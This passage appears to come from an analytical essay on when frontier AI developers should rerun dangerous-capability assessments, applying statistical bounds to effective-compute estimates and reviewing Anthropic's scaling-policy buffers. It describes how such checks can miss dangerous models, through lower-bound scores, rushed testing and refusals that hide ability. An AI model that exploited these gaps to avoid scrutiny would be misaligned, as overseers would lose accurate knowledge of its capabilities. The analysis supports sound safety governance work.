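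Whatever multiple the developer expected beforehand, the upper-end rule skips the assessment at most 5% of the time when the true multiple is 4× or more. If the true multiple is 5×, the rule skips a needed assessment 1.4% of the time, while comparing the middle of the estimate with 4× skips it 29% of the time. Both figures assume that the errors are log-normal. A badly wrong scaling exponent or loss floor can produce larger errors than that distribution predicts, so the real miss rate is likely to be somewhat higher.

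### Choosing the level of confidence

The 95% level is a convention borrowed from statistics, and a developer could choose another. Let p be the chance that the true multiple is above the trigger, M the loss from missing such a jump, and A the loss from a needless assessment. Reassessing is better when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × A. A developer using the 95% bound reassesses when p is above 5%, which treats a missed jump as 19 times as bad as a needless assessment.

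| Cost of a missed jump, in needless assessments | Acceptable chance of a miss | Working trigger with an error of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4× |
| 4 | 20% | 2.8× |
| 19 | 5% | 2.05× |
| 99 | 1% | 1.56× |

Nobody has a good figure for M, but it must depend on how close the last assessed model was to a dangerous level. In a comment under *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team reasoned similarly, conceding that Anthropic's early tests had significantly underestimated its models but saying the models were far enough from the thresholds that better testing was unlikely to have shown them crossing. A developer can reasonably accept a 20% chance of a miss if the last assessed model was that far away, but even 5% looks high if it was just short of a threshold.

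### Doubt about what to measure

The range around an estimate describes random error, such as an unlucky training run or a noisy test score. More measurements shrink that range, but they don't resolve doubt about which metric to use. If a new model is 8× ahead on code and 2× ahead on everything else, both figures may be accurate to within 10%, and further testing won't make them agree. It would also be a mistake to treat them as noisy readings of a single true value near 4×, because no such value exists. Before it sees the results, the developer should decide which figure the trigger refers to, because otherwise it may choose whichever one avoids an assessment.

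A weighted average is the least noisy choice. If four equally weighted domains each have an independent error of a factor of 1.5, the average has an error of about a factor of 1.22. But the average can hide a large gain in one domain, such as the 8× on code.

Taking the highest multiple across the risk-relevant domains fits the purpose better, because a gain in cyberattack capability can raise risk even if the model hasn't improved at biology. The developer would reassess if the upper bound for any domain reached 4×. It wouldn't need to widen the bounds to allow for testing several domains, because it would skip reassessment only if every domain's bound was below 4×. If any domain's true multiple were above 4×, the developer would therefore skip reassessment at most 5% of the time.

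Taking the highest domain can cause many false alarms. If all four domains are truly at 2×, with independent errors of a factor of 1.5, each has a 47% chance of a false alarm, and the chance of at least one is 92%. With errors of a factor of 1.1, the chance of at least one is close to zero. Taking the highest domain is therefore practical only for a developer that measures each domain well.

The highest multiple may also be high only because extra training compute barely helps on that test, as Davidson and colleagues warn. Minerva's extra training was equivalent to 1,700× the training compute on competition maths by one estimate, but only about 5× on school maths problems. A developer that gets 1,700× in one domain should treat it as "probably above 4×" and then check how many more problems the model solves.

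The developer could also use the least favourable accounting convention, which for a student model trained on another model's outputs usually means counting all of the teacher's training compute. That would force an assessment of nearly any student whose teacher took a lot of compute to train, and it isn't a reliable ceiling, since a student can outdo its teacher on particular tests. For a finished student, it is better to estimate effective compute by matching its performance to that of other models, using the domain that gives the highest estimate. The least favourable count is still useful before the student is trained, when there is nothing to test.

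### Lower bounds err in the unsafe direction

Many published gains are lower bounds, including several that Davidson and colleagues calculated from pairs of models. Reporting a lower bound is careful when researchers are arguing that a technique is useful, because a larger true gain would only strengthen their case.

Using the same lower bound to decide whether to reassess is careless. "At least 2×" could mean 10×, and a developer that enters it as 2× will make its estimate too low. A lower bound settles the question only if it is already above 4×, in which case an assessment is due.

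If a model trained with the old recipe and more compute outperforms one trained with the new recipe, the ratio of their compute is an upper bound on the new recipe's gain. Minerva with 62 billion parameters did slightly worse than the plain 540-billion-parameter PaLM on two of the easier tests, and the larger model had taken about nine times the compute, so Davidson and colleagues could conclude that the gain on those tests was below 9×. A developer can set up such a comparison by training one small model with the new recipe and another with the old recipe and three times the compute. If the old recipe's model does better on every relevant test, the new recipe's gain at that scale is below 3×. If the full-size model then uses 1.2 times the physical compute of the last assessed model, it has less than 3.6 times the effective compute, provided the gain does not grow with scale.

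Scores on dangerous-capability tests are lower bounds too. *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024) points out that an evaluation can demonstrate a dangerous capability but can't establish its upper limit. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating results as lower bounds and keeping conservative margins in decisions, because better prompts or scaffolding might reveal more capability.

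The direction of the error depends on which model the tests underestimate. Testers usually spend weeks getting the best performance out of a model in a full assessment, but may give its successor only a quick automated run. That makes the successor look weaker than it is and the estimated compute multiple too low. Running the same tests with the same effort on both models avoids this bias.

### Margins in Anthropic's policies

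The first version of the policy, from 2023, had the 6× buffer between a warning from the tests and a dangerous level of capability. Anthropic made the buffer larger than the 4× testing interval so that training could continue during the tests. It explained that a run could overshoot the level where it was supposed to stop, because developers train models in discrete sizes and serious tests take a long time.

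The 6× buffer leaves less margin than it seems to if the developer also has to estimate when the model reaches 4×. If the estimate is typically off by a factor of 1.5, there is a 16% chance that the true multiple has already passed 6× when the estimate reaches 4×. If training then continues during a month of testing, with effective compute growing at the industry's pace of about 12× a year, the chance rises to 31% by the end of the month.

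Anthropic also suggested that more dangerous models might need a test after every 2× increase in effective compute. With an error of 1.5, the upper end reaches 2× when the estimate is only 1.03×, so almost any new model would need a test. A lower threshold requires a more precise estimate.

Version 2.0 removed the buffer in October 2024 because Anthropic thought the science of evaluations was too immature to determine how large it should be. The company added that specific methods could become outdated as research advanced, and called a precise buffer an aspirational goal. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still describes buffers as current practice. Since nobody can run evaluations constantly, developers choose a margin, in effective compute or in months, and look for test results that would show a model is at least that far from a dangerous level.

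Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had no fixed buffer, but several of its rules worked like margins. One let the officer responsible for the policy order a full assessment below 4×. It gave the officer no power to waive an assessment, so it could only add caution. How much it added would depend on what the officer knew. An officer who heard only that a model was "at 3×" would have less reason to step in than one who heard that the range went up to 5.8×.

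The same officer could shorten the 4× interval for a model just below a dangerous threshold but had no formula for doing so. The upper-end rule provides one. If the developer thinks the dangerous level is 3× away and its estimates are typically off by a factor of 1.5, the next assessment is due when the estimate reaches about 1.5×.

The strictest rule paused training at 1× the effective compute of a model whose required security was not yet in place, which left no allowance for error. With a typical error of a factor of 1.5, the upper end of the estimate's range reaches 1× when the estimate itself is about 0.5×. If effective compute rose in step with the compute spent, a run that would end at 3× would have to pause about a sixth of the way through instead of a third.

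The six-month rule provided another kind of margin because it didn't depend on the estimate. At the industry's pace, effective compute grows about 3.4× in six months, so on average a developer would reach the six-month deadline and the 4× trigger at nearly the same time. A developer whose estimates were consistently too low would still have to test on schedule.

Under the policy, Anthropic had to show in a full assessment that a model was safely below each threshold, and if it could not, it would act as though the model had crossed that threshold. The preliminary assessment had the opposite default, since a model that didn't qualify needed no further testing. Anthropic did not say what to do if it couldn't tell whether a model qualified. The upper-end rule would extend the stricter default to this stage.

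The current policy has a similar gap. Anthropic must do an extra analysis of a new release only once it determines that the model is "significantly more capable", so a doubtful case can wait for the next Risk Report.

### The cost of false alarms

One objection to wide bounds is that they would trigger assessments constantly. At the industry's pace, a developer's effective compute grows 4× in about seven months, 2.05× in three and a half months, and 1.26× in about five weeks. A full assessment took about a month, so if 1.26× growth triggered a new one, testers would hardly finish one assessment before starting the next.

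Anthropic's original three-month schedule was roughly this demanding, and it moved to six months partly to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". In its review of the first year, Anthropic reported that its latest evaluations had finished three days late and that the delay had improved their quality. The objection is therefore about safety as well as cost, because a rushed assessment can miss a dangerous skill, and its results then become the reference for the next comparison.

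One benefit of frequent assessment is that it keeps the chain short. Suppose each release has 1.5× the effective compute of the one before, and each link has an error factor of 1.5. At the second release the chained estimate is 2.25×, which is above the two-link working trigger of 1.56×, so the developer reassesses and the count of links starts again. The 1.26× trigger for three links is never used. But the developer still assesses every second release, whereas using the middle of the estimate would have delayed reassessment until the fourth, at 5.1×.

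It is better to put a simple test between the estimate and the full assessment. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic might start with a multiple-choice test for some risks and do the thorough version only if the model scored highly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a similar scheme from Microsoft, which first runs benchmarks of general abilities, such as scientific reasoning, autonomy and advanced software engineering, that tend to come before dangerous ones. A deeper assessment then indicates whether the model has the dangerous capability and at what level of risk.

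When the upper end of the estimate reaches 4×, the developer first runs a short set of automated tests on the new model and the last assessed one, in every risk-relevant domain. It then runs the full assessment if the new model is clearly ahead in any domain or close to a warning level. This way, a false alarm uses perhaps a day or two of computer time instead of a month of the testers' work.

The cheap tests will miss some models too. If the upper-end rule misses 5% of the models that need an assessment and the cheap tests miss 10% of the rest, the developer misses about 14.5% overall. To miss fewer, the developer needs to set a low bar for the cheap tests. Davidson and colleagues suggest lowering either the success rate at which a task counts as passed or the number of tasks a model has to pass. They note that Anthropic's 2023 policy counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10%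 of its attempts, and considered the threshold reached if the model passed half of the tasks. The developer also has to run the tests on a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, because, as Anthropic warned, a commercial model may refuse a task it is able to do, which would look like a lack of ability.

More precise estimates would also reduce false alarms. If the developer can cut its typical error from a factor of 1.5 to 1.1, the working trigger rises from 2.05× to 3.4×, and at the industry's pace the time between assessments grows from three and a half months to six. An error that small may not be achievable when the developer has to extrapolate a new recipe's gain over several orders of magnitude, but it is more plausible when two finished models are tested side by side.

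A developer with an estimate of 3× could therefore measure again before deciding, as long as it combines the new result with the old one. If it keeps measuring until one result falls below the working trigger and discards the others, the 5% limit no longer holds.

The people who make the decision also need more than a yes or no. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) argues that people deciding whether to deploy a model benefit from knowing how confident to be in a safety claim and what the main remaining doubts are. For effective compute, they might be told that the estimate is 2.4× with an upper end of 4.7×, that the largest doubt is the old recipe's scaling exponent, and that nothing has been measured in biology yet.
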